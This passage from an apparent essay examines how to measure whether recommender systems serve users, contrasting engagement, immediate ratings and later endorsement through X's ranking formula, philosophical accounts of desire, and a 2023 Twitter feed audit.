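# Do users want what a system delivers? Measuring endorsement on reflection against behaviour in the moment

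## Behaviour, immediate ratings and later endorsement

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products people see on services such as YouTube, TikTok and X, based mostly on records of what people do while using the service. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect comparable records from conversations. But people often report afterwards that they did not want what they got. Anyone assessing whether these systems give users what they want therefore has to decide what to measure and when to ask.

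Suppose a student opens a short-video app at ten in the evening, meaning to watch for ten minutes. She stops at half past eleven, after about a hundred videos, most of which she watched to the end. Twice the app showed her a one-question survey about the video she had just seen, and both times she picked "very good". The next morning she is tired, and she tells a friend that she wishes she had gone to bed and does not want more evenings like that one.

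Three measures of this evening give conflicting results. *Engagement* is user behaviour that a system can log during use, such as clicks, watch time, replies and session length. Hers was high. An *immediate rating* is an explicit answer that a user gives during use or just after it, and both of hers were favourable. *Endorsement* is a user's judgement, outside the moment of use, that they are glad of what they received or want it to continue, and she did not give it. Immediate ratings and endorsement are easy to confuse because both are *stated preferences*, which users give when asked.

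The student may have answered honestly and remembered correctly both times. She rated the videos one at a time, and each delayed her sleep only a little, but the hundred together kept her up late. In the morning she was also comparing the evening with an earlier bedtime, which the survey question had left out. Philosophers dispute whether the morning judgement deserves more authority than the evening choice, but the two are different measurements either way.

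Two field studies of regret show how much it matters when people are asked. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, followed 17 Android users for a week with an app that took a screenshot every five seconds during sampled sessions. At eight each evening, the app reminded participants to review the day's sessions using the screenshots and rate their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". The researchers chose the evening partly to avoid interrupting people, but mainly because regret involves a comparison with what one might have done instead, and people may need time to make it. The delay ranges from most of a day for a session at breakfast to half an hour for one at half past seven in the evening. Even so, these ratings are much closer to endorsement than answers to a question inside the feed.

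Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) also asked about regret in *Before You Scroll Again*, but their app sent the question as soon as a participant left a social media app, and they discarded answers that came more than an hour late. Their 1,445 session scores from 21 people are therefore immediate ratings by the definitions above, despite the word "regret" in the question. Within the hour, the length of the delay had no visible relation to the score, which is reassuring about the data but does not show how the same people would have answered the next day. Logged behaviour predicted even these immediate ratings poorly. Session length correlated with regret at only 0.20, compared with 0.48 for participants' own sense of having stayed longer than intended. The immediate ratings also did not all measure the same thing, since regret and meaningfulness, rated at the same moment for the same session,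 correlated at −0.18.

Most of what the industry calls satisfaction data consists of immediate ratings. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about single items. Typical questions are whether a post was worth the user's time, whether the user wants more posts like it, or what the user thought of a video. These surveys add information that clicks lack. But users answer in the middle of the activity whose value is in question, so a platform can raise its scores for years without learning whether users are glad, on reflection, of the time they spent.

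Some platforms come closer to measuring later endorsement. Cunningham and colleagues mention surveys that ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. If a night has passed, the user is judging the session from outside it. But the surveys miss anyone who deleted the app in disgust, because they reach only people who come back, at the moment they have decided to use the product again.

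### Why behaviour is the default

Relying on logs assumes that what a person chooses shows what the person wants, an idea economists call *revealed preference*. This is a reasonable place to start. Choosing to watch a video means giving up time for everything else, whereas a survey answer requires no such sacrifice. Choices are also plentiful, since an active user makes hundreds of them in a day, while even a large survey programme covers only a small fraction of users and items. They are harder to fake than answers, because a person can claim to love documentaries without spending hours watching them. There is also a moral argument for relying on choices, since a designer who overrides them in favour of what people ought to like is substituting his own taste for theirs.

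Feeds only weakly meet the first of these conditions. When the next video starts by itself, users need almost no effort to continue but some effort to stop, so each "choice" is weaker evidence of what they want than buying a cinema ticket is. Some economists describe the result as a conflict between an impulsive and a deliberate self. Engagement data also represent users unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small share of users commonly produces the majority of engagements, and that people can game the data.

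A more careful position is that behaviour is evidence of what people value, and that some actions are stronger evidence than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) give the standard examples of misleading engagement, in which a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is about, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They built a statistical model on Twitter data in which "value" is a hidden variable and each action shifts the probability that the user valued the post. To tie this variable to something observable, they assumed that users do not value posts on which they click "See less often". In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger than a click. Because clicking "See less often" is itself an immediate judgement, the model corrects engagement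 by what users reject on the spot and would not register the student's regret the next morning.

### How a ranking system scores items

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public view of a large ranking system, because the company has released parts of its code since 2023. When a user opens the For You feed, the system goes through roughly these steps:

1. It gathers candidate posts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the number at about 1,500 in the 2023 version, half of them from accounts the user follows; Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, give some 1,700 for the 2025 version.
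2. It removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from blocked accounts.
3. A model predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to take each of a number of actions. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, sharing and lingering on the post, but also muting the author and reporting the post.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
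5. It sorts the posts by this score, with some adjustments (it marks down repeated posts by one author, for instance), and mixes in advertisements.

The fourth step is a plain weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action and wᵢ is its weight. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. According to Li and Gao, the 2023 version weighted a reply at 13.5, a retweet at 1.0 and a like at 0.5.

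Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives post A a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, and gives post B 0.5%, 3% and 30%. Post A scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33, and post B scores about 0.25, so the user sees A first. In August 2026 X published weights that gave a reply a weight of only 5.0. If only that weight changes, A falls to 0.16 and B to about 0.21, so the order reverses even though the user's predicted behaviour is the same. Li and Gao observe that predicting reactions is a forecasting task, while deciding how much each reaction is worth is a judgement by the platform.

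In 2023, X gave a reply far more weight than a retweet, whereas in the model that Milli and colleagues fitted, a retweet was the better sign that the user valued the post. The two orderings need not contradict each other, since a ranking weight may also make up for how rare an action is, or reflect what replies do for other users. But a high weight does not prove that the action expresses satisfaction. The formula does not include the student's judgement the next morning. That judgement could be included only if somebody collected such judgements, trained a model to predict them, and gave the prediction its own weight.

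Real ranking systems are more complex than the formula. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a full ranking function often contains hundreds of further terms and modifications, including scores for the quality of an item. *Recommended Selves* (2026) treats the combination of engagement predictions as only the core of the ranking, and quotes Thorburn, Bengani and Stray as saying that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". X's published code is also incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release back from the user's timeline and found 13 points at which it relied on models, lists or settings that the company had not published. An outside researcher can therefore describe what kind of objective X pursues (the quantity a system is trained or tuned to maximise), but often cannot say how much each part counts.

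### Why platforms rank by predicted engagement

Platform managers mostly watch *retention*, which is whether a user returns to the product after a given time, such as the next day or the next month. Retention is slow to measure and hard to trace to any one post, so engineers rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, which they can predict for every post within a fraction of a second. Engagement serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one managers care about.

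The proxy appears to work. Several platforms told the workshop that users they kept on a roughly chronological feed spent less time on the service and returned less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. The public figures cover only part of this claim. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook experiment in which time spent fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the test ended. A similar change in 2020 cut time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

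All of these numbers measure engagement or exposure, and ranking for engagement unsurprisingly produces more of it. The evidence on retention comes from the platforms' own reports. I would not dismiss them, since several companies reported effects in the same direction and had little reason to run a costly system that drove users away, but nobody outside the companies can check the size of the effect.

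The comparison also flatters engagement somewhat, because the ranked feeds in these tests contained many other terms besides predicted engagement.

Short-term engagement and long-term retention can also move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time too. Clicks dropped at first, but the company reported higher retention in the long run. Facebook removed some of its quality terms, such as the penalty on clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An experiment of one or two weeks, the usual length for launch decisions according to Cunningham and colleagues, would have favoured removing the quality terms.

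Retention is still behaviour, however. The user chooses to return while away from the feed, so the choice is closer to a considered decision than watching one more video at eleven at night. But the student may well open the app again the following evening out of habit or because her friends are there, and the company will count her as retained.

### Endorsement, well-being and the social good

Endorsement is a person's judgement of what they received, and it can differ in either direction from the effect on their well-being, or how their life is going. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. They ask whether a platform may, or must, go against her stated wish if research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. She might endorse the videos the next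 morning and again a month later, and a survey of endorsement would then count them as a success. Someone else may resent an evening of grim news even though it led him to see a doctor in time.

Scales of general well-being are a poor substitute for asking about endorsement, because sleep, money, work and family affect well-being scores far more than a feed does. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the effects of a large ranking change and found that general well-being was no different in a group that had gone six months without the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that such effects are usually smaller than a twentieth of a standard deviation (the typical spread between people). Users may or may not have been glad of a change that had no measured effect on their general well-being.

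A user can be sincerely glad to have seen a post that harms someone else, such as one that spreads a false accusation against a neighbour. Participants in the workshop had often seen clear differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and only the first question is about the user's own preference. Stray and colleagues note that serving individuals alone can leave society worse off. High endorsement therefore does not show that a system is harmless, and a platform that wants to know about harm has to measure it separately.

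### The decisions a measurer faces

Someone who sets out to measure endorsement has to settle several things, and the earlier ones constrain the later:

1. What the measure is meant to capture. Milli and colleagues treat value as social scientists treat political ideology or quality of life: nobody can observe it directly, so the researcher must first define it and afterwards show that the measure fits the definition. "Satisfaction" is too vague for this purpose.
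2. How much authority to give the later judgement where it conflicts with the choice.
3. The unit: a single item, a session, or the product over some weeks. The student's case turns on this, since her videos pass and her evening fails.
4. The delay. The user must be out of the session but still able to remember it, and a reminder such as the screenshots that Guo and colleagues used can stretch the interval.
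5. Whom to ask and in what words, including how to reach people who use the product rarely or have left it.
6. How to correct for those who do not answer, and for answers that reflect mood or politeness.
7. How to join the answers to the logs, so that a low score points to particular kinds of use and not merely to a bad week.
8. What the result may change. A company can train a system on predicted endorsement, forbid changes that lower it, or only keep watch on it, and each use demands more or less of the measurement.

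## Does a person's later judgement settle what they want?

A subscriber to a streaming service watches two episodes of a dating show on most weekday evenings. He laughs at it, messages his sister about it, and gives it five stars. On Sunday, in a survey about his week, he says he should be watching documentaries. Four of them have been in his watch list, unwatched, since the spring. The service will conclude that it is failing him if it treats the Sunday answer as decisive, and that it serves him well if it ignores that answer.

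Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much weight such an answer deserves, often using drug addiction as their example. On the main accounts, a later judgement has authority only if it involves something more, such as a preference about one's own desires, a view of what is worth doing, or better information. The subscriber's answer may involve none of these.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

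The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the best-known case for reflection. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire to do something, such as watch the show, a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act that person's *will*. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular desire be one's will, and Frankfurt considers such volitions essential to being a person.

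He illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. A log of their drug use would show no difference between them. Nor does the subscriber's viewing log show whether he is trying and failing to resist the show, has never thought about it, or would be sorry to stop enjoying it.

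His Sunday answer leaves open whether he has any desire to watch the documentaries. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to have the desire but not to act on it, and he may have no wish to take the drug. Many people want to want documentaries in this way. They would like to look forward to a film about medieval trade, but they have no intention of watching one tonight. Someone with a second-order volition wants a desire to move him to act, which is possible only if he already has that desire. If the subscriber has such a volition, he already feels some desire to watch the documentaries, and the service could reasonably encourage it. If he has only the doctor's sort of wish, a row of documentaries at the top of his screen would not give him anything he wants.

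A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should count for more than the desire it is about. The subscriber may be just as divided over it. He may want to prefer documentaries but also be tired of the snobbery behind that wish. Watson (1975) argued against Frankfurt in *Free Agency* that adding second-order desires to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. If a third-order desire is needed to settle the conflict, a fourth may be needed to settle a conflict over the third, and so on without end.

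Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty. He argued that a person can end the series of higher-order desires without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires, because such a commitment leaves no further question open. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work need not ask whether he wants to want to want it. Watson replied that this answer is either lame or an admission that the commitment, rather than the order of the desire, settles what the person wants.

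Watson's objection refutes the claim that a desire has authority because it is about another desire, but not the claim that it has authority because the person is decisively committed to it. Researchers can use a survey to look for that commitment. If the subscriber gives the same answer in March and June, and has tried to change his evenings in between, he has shown a commitment that a single complaint would not show.

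Frankfurt also concedes in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. These volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, for which it is enough to know which desire a person sides with. Anyone measuring endorsement to find out whether the person sides with the better desire needs a further argument.

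### Values, cravings and inherited guilt

Watson replaces higher and lower desires with two independent sources of motivation. When a person *values* something, he judges it good or worth doing and wants it for that reason. Appetites and passions produce desires regardless of what he judges good. Sometimes he sees nothing good in what he desires, like Watson's squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. More often he sees some good in it but desires it more strongly than he values it. The subscriber is probably in this position, since he thinks fun is worth having but may watch more of the show than that judgement supports.

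Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that he would articulate "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. This definition provides the best philosophical argument for asking people outside the moment of use. Watson notes that a desire can colour someone's evaluations while it lasts, so that he sincerely calls its object worthwhile only during the craving. A five-star rating given at ten in the evening, while the next episode loads, may be an evaluation of this kind. But the cool moment can come before the temptation as well as after it. The plan the subscriber makes on Sunday for the coming week is as good a guide to his values as his judgement of the week before.

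But people can also be cool and honest and still report something other than their values. Watson's example is a man raised to avoid divorce in all cases, who still feels averse to it although he sees no justification for staying in his marriage. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. Watson nevertheless treats them like cravings, as motives that persist whatever the person now judges. The "should" in the subscriber's answer may express one of them. If his parents allowed only the news and nature films, he may feel guilty about the dating show and yet be unable to say what is wrong with it. In that case, on Watson's account, his judgement favours watching the show.

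One way to find out is to ask for his reasons, and another is to look at his behaviour. Valuing something partly means wanting it, so if a person never felt inclined to act on an alleged value, even in suitable circumstances, Watson would take this as evidence that he does not hold it. Leaving four documentaries unwatched on weekday evenings proves little, because the subscriber may be too tired for them. If he also skips them on free Saturday mornings, the case that he values them becomes weak. Behaviour is therefore evidence of what people value even in a theory that does not equate the two.

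Watson also does not rank serious activities above pleasurable ones. People value meals partly because they enjoy eating when hungry, and they would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their food. Similarly, the subscriber could value a silly evening for its silliness.

Watson's theory is hard to apply in a survey because respondents must know what they value. He admits that valuing is hard to define in a non-trivial way, and that crediting most people with a coherent plan of life is something of a fiction. Many respondents will have no settled view about how much television, and what kind, belongs in a good life, and some will make one up to answer the survey.

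### What a better-informed self would want

A decisive, calm and sincere judgement can still rest on a mistake. The subscriber may wrongly believe that documentaries would relax him as well as the show does. Full-information accounts try to avoid this problem by equating a person's good with what he would want if he knew the facts.

Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, proposed a test that he called cognitive psychotherapy, although it involves no therapist. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Brandt summarised this as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). The test is stricter than Frankfurt's. Under the definition that Murphy (1999) quotes, even a wholehearted desire is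 irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts.

Brandt's procedure, cognitive psychotherapy, can also remove high-minded preferences. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new post if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy might well extinguish that aversion. A feeling that educated people watch documentaries may be no harder to remove, so the procedure could as easily rid the subscriber of his guilt about the dating show as of his liking for it.

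In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) defines a person's good by what an idealised version of that person would advise. He imagines a person A turned into A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows all the facts about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in reasoning from ends to means. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's situation. What A+ wants for himself doesn't count, because his needs differ from A's.

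Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie who acts as his adviser, knows that clear fluids would help. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, drinks clear fluids and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton explains the difference by how well each man's wants matched his interests. Lonnie needs fluids because of facts about his body and surroundings, and the adviser's wish only reflects those facts.

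If that is right, a survey answer about one's own good is an opinion on a matter of fact, like Lonnie's opinion about milk. A fully informed version of the subscriber might know that he falls asleep twenty minutes into any documentary and that the show gives him and his sister most of what they talk about. Or he might know that late episodes spoil his sleep and that the documentaries would absorb him once he got past the opening. The subscriber who answers the survey on Sunday knows only some of this. Railton also does not presume that documentaries are better for people. He allows that some people may need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish, and would rather call a philistine desire aesthetically poor than deny that its object could be good for the person.

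Railton suggests that giving a person the information needed to correct his wants may change his psychology, and so change what is being measured. Even reflecting on their preferences tends to change the preferences people then express. A service that shows a subscriber a chart of his viewing hours before asking whether he is glad he watched that much may produce some of the regret it then records.

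### Whether the informed self is possible, and why anyone should obey it

Velleman objects that Brandt's procedure has no single outcome, because the same fact can be pictured vividly in several ways, and each may move a person differently. Ninety minutes on each of twenty evenings is thirty hours a month. "Thirty hours last month" sounds like waste, while "an hour and a half after work" sounds like an ordinary way to unwind. Both descriptions are true and easy to picture. If the subscriber would regret the first but not mind the second, the facts alone do not determine what he would want if he knew them. A chart of viewing hours has the same problem, because someone has to choose its scale.

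*Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that the procedure also favours self-scrutiny and analysis over spontaneous self-expression. The chapter treats this as harmless because rational dialogue requires that much. This defence is weaker for a survey, because the preferences of people who enjoy analysing themselves will tend to look sounder.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) attacks the idea that one mind could hold all the relevant knowledge, and calls the approach "unworkable". To compare two ways of living, a person apparently has to know what each is like from the inside, and he can learn some of this only by living that way. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways an ideal judge might gain this knowledge.

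A judge who lives the lives one after another carries knowledge from the earlier ones into the later ones. For example, he might spend a year on documentaries, one of which explains how producers stage quarrels on dating shows. When he then watches the dating show, he can't learn what it is like for the subscriber, who doesn't know this. If he instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, he has one verdict from a year in which the show seemed trivial and another from a year in which documentaries seemed dull. Nothing in the procedure determines which verdict he should keep.

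Even if these difficulties can be solved, Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks what authority the resulting person would have. Anyone who had experienced so many lives from the inside would have changed beyond recognition, and the actual person may reasonably wonder why this stranger's wishes should bind him. A milder form of the difficulty arises between one ordinary day and the next. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends the older view that comparing utility is as much a problem within one person as it is between people.

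In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) challenges those who think that desires make things good for people. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time depended on what the watch showed, we would have no reason to check. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for him, it seems arbitrary to count only the desires he would have after an ideal briefing. If the briefing instead helps him find out what is good, then goodness does not come from his desires. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) mentions Lin, who avoids the question by arguing that an account of welfare does not need to idealise desires in this way.

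Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends informed desires against Enoch, fifteen years after arguing that full information cannot work. He thinks people should be informed so that their desires respond to what an option is really like. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it doesn't want it now, but eating it would benefit him. A careful test of which ice cream a person likes best would have him cleanse his palate between flavours, keep him equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These steps need no outside standard of which flavour is best, because they only ensure that he is judging the flavours themselves.

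This modest version is the one a measurer can use. According to the outline of Sobel's earlier argument, the objections lose most of their force if the informed judge doesn't have to be infallible. No respondent will know everything, but a measurer can ask whether he knows the options he is comparing. By the ice-cream standard, the subscriber knows one option very well and has hardly tried the other. His Sunday answer compares about two hundred episodes he remembers with documentaries he imagines.

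### When impulse tracks the better reasons

All these accounts let reflection correct impulse, but they contain little about impulse correcting reflection. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment*, Nomy Arpaly (2000) describes Emily, a chemistry doctoral student who has always thought she should take the degree. In the programme she grows restless and unhappy. The work does not suit her talents, and the people who thrive there are very unlike her. She notices these things but leaves them out when she deliberates about her career. One day she quits on an impulse, calls herself lazy and irrational, and feels a relief she cannot explain.

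Arpaly argues that Emily acted more rationally by going against her best judgement than she would have by following it, because her feelings responded to good reasons that her deliberation ignored. A survey the following Sunday might have recorded that she was not glad of what she had done.

The subscriber could be like her. Suppose he works all day at a hospital reception desk. By evening he wants to laugh, to follow something without effort, and to have his sister for company. Given what he cares about, these are reasons, and he responds to them when he chooses a show, even though on Sunday he thinks only about what a well-read man would watch. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, similarly suggests that a desire may belong to a person because of its role in his life or its relation to his other desires, whether or not he freely adopted it. His desire for a show he has watched with his sister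 in the evenings for years may be more truly his than a resolution he has never acted on.

Arpaly's argument about Emily depends on her unhappiness having been a response to real features of her situation. Arpaly does not claim that impulses are generally wise. If the subscriber watches on hard days, or when his sister is watching, and stops when he has to get up early, his viewing also varies with his reasons. If he watches the same amount whether he is tired or rested, alone or in company, and goes on because the next episode starts by itself, Arpaly's argument does not justify his viewing. Anyone who overrides his Sunday judgement in favour of his impulses should have evidence that his viewing varies with his reasons.

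### Choices made under suspect conditions

Economists meet the problem in the form of conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to deal with it without first asking what the person really wants. They describe each choice by the set of options, X, and by the *ancillary conditions*, d. These are features such as a default, a form of words or the time of choosing, which may sway a person although they have no bearing on how good the options are. An option x then counts as better for someone than an option y only if he never picks y when x is also available:

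x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

C(X, d) stands for what he chooses from X under conditions d, and P* for "is unambiguously better than".

Suppose the service lets the subscriber choose in advance what to watch. On Sunday he picks a documentary for Tuesday. On Tuesday evening, a new episode of the show is about to start automatically, and he picks that instead. He has now chosen each option over the other once, so neither is unambiguously better. To rank them, someone has to remove one of the two situations from the admissible set, and whichever option he chose in the remaining situation then counts as better.

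Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to remove a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood his options, for instance because he failed to notice or process information about them. If the subscriber believed that he was starting a single episode and the service ran four, his choice is suspect. If he was tired but knew what the show was and how long it lasted, he made no such mistake, even if he regrets the choice afterwards. His Sunday choice may also be suspect if he overestimated how much energy he would have on Tuesday. His survey answer does not count as a choice under this scheme. It can help show that he misunderstood something, but it cannot override what he picked.

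Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, doubt that removing errors reveals a true preference. *Preference purification* tries to work out what people would have chosen had they made no errors of reasoning. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for this inner chooser. For example, a diner might take cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with flawless attention, memory and logic, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and no rule of reasoning requires him to want the same dish both times.

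This argument is strong against anyone who assumes that the subscriber must really prefer either the show or documentaries. He may prefer the show on Tuesdays and documentaries on Sundays, with no mistake in either choice and no deeper ranking to discover. The argument is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's comparison rule, which lets an analyst report that the choices conflict. The dispute matters when the analyst decides whether to remove a choice. Removing an evening because the subscriber expected one episode and got four corrects for a false belief, which doesn't require assuming an inner chooser. But if the analyst removes it because a sensible person would have gone to bed, he is assuming the preference he was supposed to find.

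As an alternative, Sugden has argued elsewhere for judging institutions by the opportunities they give people to get what they want at the time. On that view, the service should check whether the subscriber could easily have watched something else, and should not try to work out his true preferences.

### Experience and memory

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, from a remembering self, which looks back and decides what to do next. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) defended the experiencing self. They set out conditions under which the value of an episode is the sum of the pleasure or displeasure at each moment, U = ∫ u(t) dt, whatever the person later remembers.

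Suppose, with invented figures, that the subscriber's pleasure averages 7 during ninety minutes of the show and 5 during a documentary of the same length, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The totals are 630 for the show and 450 for the documentary, so the show gives him more pleasure. If he would also spend half an hour the next day thinking about the documentary at a level of 6, instead of half an hour at 0, that adds 180 and makes the totals equal. Measuring his pleasure only while he watches would miss that 180.

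Researchers can later ask people either to recall an experience or to judge it. The answer to "How much did you enjoy it?" is a memory, and it can be false. People do misremember how much they enjoyed an episode, so records made at the time are better evidence of their enjoyment. The answer to "Are you glad that you spent the evening on it?" is a judgement in which enjoyment is one consideration among several. The subscriber can correctly remember laughing for ninety minutes and still wish that he had called a friend. A complete record of his pleasure would not show that he is wrong, because he is not making a claim about his pleasure.

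Neither self therefore settles the whole question. The experiencing self has better evidence of how the evening felt, but no single moment contains a comparison with the evening he might have had. Researchers who care only about pleasure should sample moments and skip the endorsement survey. If they think people may care about more than pleasure, they have to ask them afterwards and accept that the answer depends partly on memory.

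### Preferences that have adapted

Endorsement can also be sincere, stable and well remembered because the person has learned to expect little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, describes an *adaptive preference* as one that a person has unconsciously adjusted to what is available. Elster does not see a loss of autonomy when people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) applies the worry to women who had grown used to deprivation and reported being content with it, and concludes that satisfaction is a poor standard for judging how people fare.

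A television catalogue is a trivial matter beside that, but the mechanism can be the same. Suppose that the service stops recommending documentaries and lets most of its licences lapse. A year later the subscriber says that he is perfectly happy with dating shows and never cared much for documentaries. His endorsement has risen while his choice has narrowed, and a survey will record an improvement. (Whether a service may change what its users want is a further question, which arises once endorsement becomes a target.)

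Accounts based only on the structure of a person's desires cannot detect this. Frankfurt's willing addict wants his craving to move him, and Frankfurt accepts that he takes the drug of his own free will even if someone else deliberately made him an addict. He says the addict and the person who addicted him may then both be fully responsible. Railton's adviser does better, because he knows what the missing alternatives would be like for the subscriber. But his advice depends on the subscriber's tastes and ability to acquire new ones, and if adaptation has weakened both, he may advise the subscriber to carry on.

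However, a change in circumstances does not by itself make the resulting preference suspect. A new parent who comes to like undemanding television may have adapted sensibly to having little energy. The important question is whether the preference would last if the other options came back. A service could test this by restoring the documentaries for a few weeks, making them as easy to start as the show, and asking the subscriber again. If he still prefers evenings with the show, his endorsement is better evidence of what he wants than it was when he had nothing to compare them with.

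### What each position implies for the question

A measurer who accepts one of these positions should ask the subscriber a different question, or in some cases do something other than ask.

| Position | What to ask or do | What to make of "I should watch documentaries" |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | "On an evening like Tuesday, which wish do you want to win?" | It counts if he wants to act on the wish, and not only to have it |
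| Watson | "Was this a worthwhile way to spend the evening? Why, or why not?" | It counts if he can give a reason that he stands by |
| Brandt and Railton | Give him the relevant facts and some experience of both options, then ask what he wants for the next such evening | It is an opinion that better information may overturn |
| Arpaly | "What did you get out of it?", compared with when he watches and when he stops | It may overlook reasons to which his viewing responds |
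| Bernheim and Rangel | Let him choose Tuesday's viewing both in advance and on the night | It is not a choice, though it may point to a misunderstanding |
| Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden | "Could you easily have watched something else?" | There may be no true preference behind it |
| The experiencing self | "How are you feeling right now?", at random moments | It has no bearing on how the evening felt |
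| Adaptive preferences | Restore the missing options for some weeks, then ask again | It may be what remains of a preference that he has given up |

On most of these positions, "Should you watch more documentaries?" is a bad question. It encourages the subscriber to recite a norm, and it doesn't specify an evening or what the documentaries would replace. A service that wants to measure endorsement could instead ask: "Last Tuesday you watched two episodes after work. Would you like to spend next Tuesday evening the same way, or would you rather do something else?" If he picks something else, a follow-up can ask what it would be and whether he has tried it lately.

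With this wording, the viewer states a wish about a course of action, which is where Watson thought evaluation starts, and can consider reasons for watching as easily as reasons for stopping. It does not give the viewer the information that Railton's adviser would have, or undo the effects of a year without documentaries. The answers should also include "I have no preference", since Frankfurt, Watson, and Infante and colleagues all give reasons to expect that some people have not made up their minds.

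## How far behaviour and endorsement come apart in practice

Researchers have rarely compared behaviour with endorsement directly, which requires a log of what someone did and the same person's later judgement of it. Guo and colleagues collected both, but from only 17 phone users. Larger studies compare engagement with something easier to obtain, such as an immediate rating, a plan made beforehand, or a general statement of values. Their results differ a good deal, partly because people are more divided over some kinds of content than others, and partly because the researchers compared different things.

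### Twitter's ranked feed and the chronological one

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report a February 2023 audit of Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had ranked for them, and covered the screen while copying so that nobody read the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. In a survey, participants then read all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

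These answers are immediate ratings, given straight after reading each tweet. But participants answered outside the feed, with no next post competing for their attention, so they may have thought a little harder than someone who answers while scrolling. The audit has no engagement data of its own, so for behaviour Milli and colleagues rely on Twitter's internal experiments, in which people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

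On average, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than chronological ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political ones. Both differences are small. If ratings of single tweets followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100, or about 45 times in 100 if both were political. The overall difference can be positive despite the political one if the algorithm chose better among the other tweets or picked fewer political ones.

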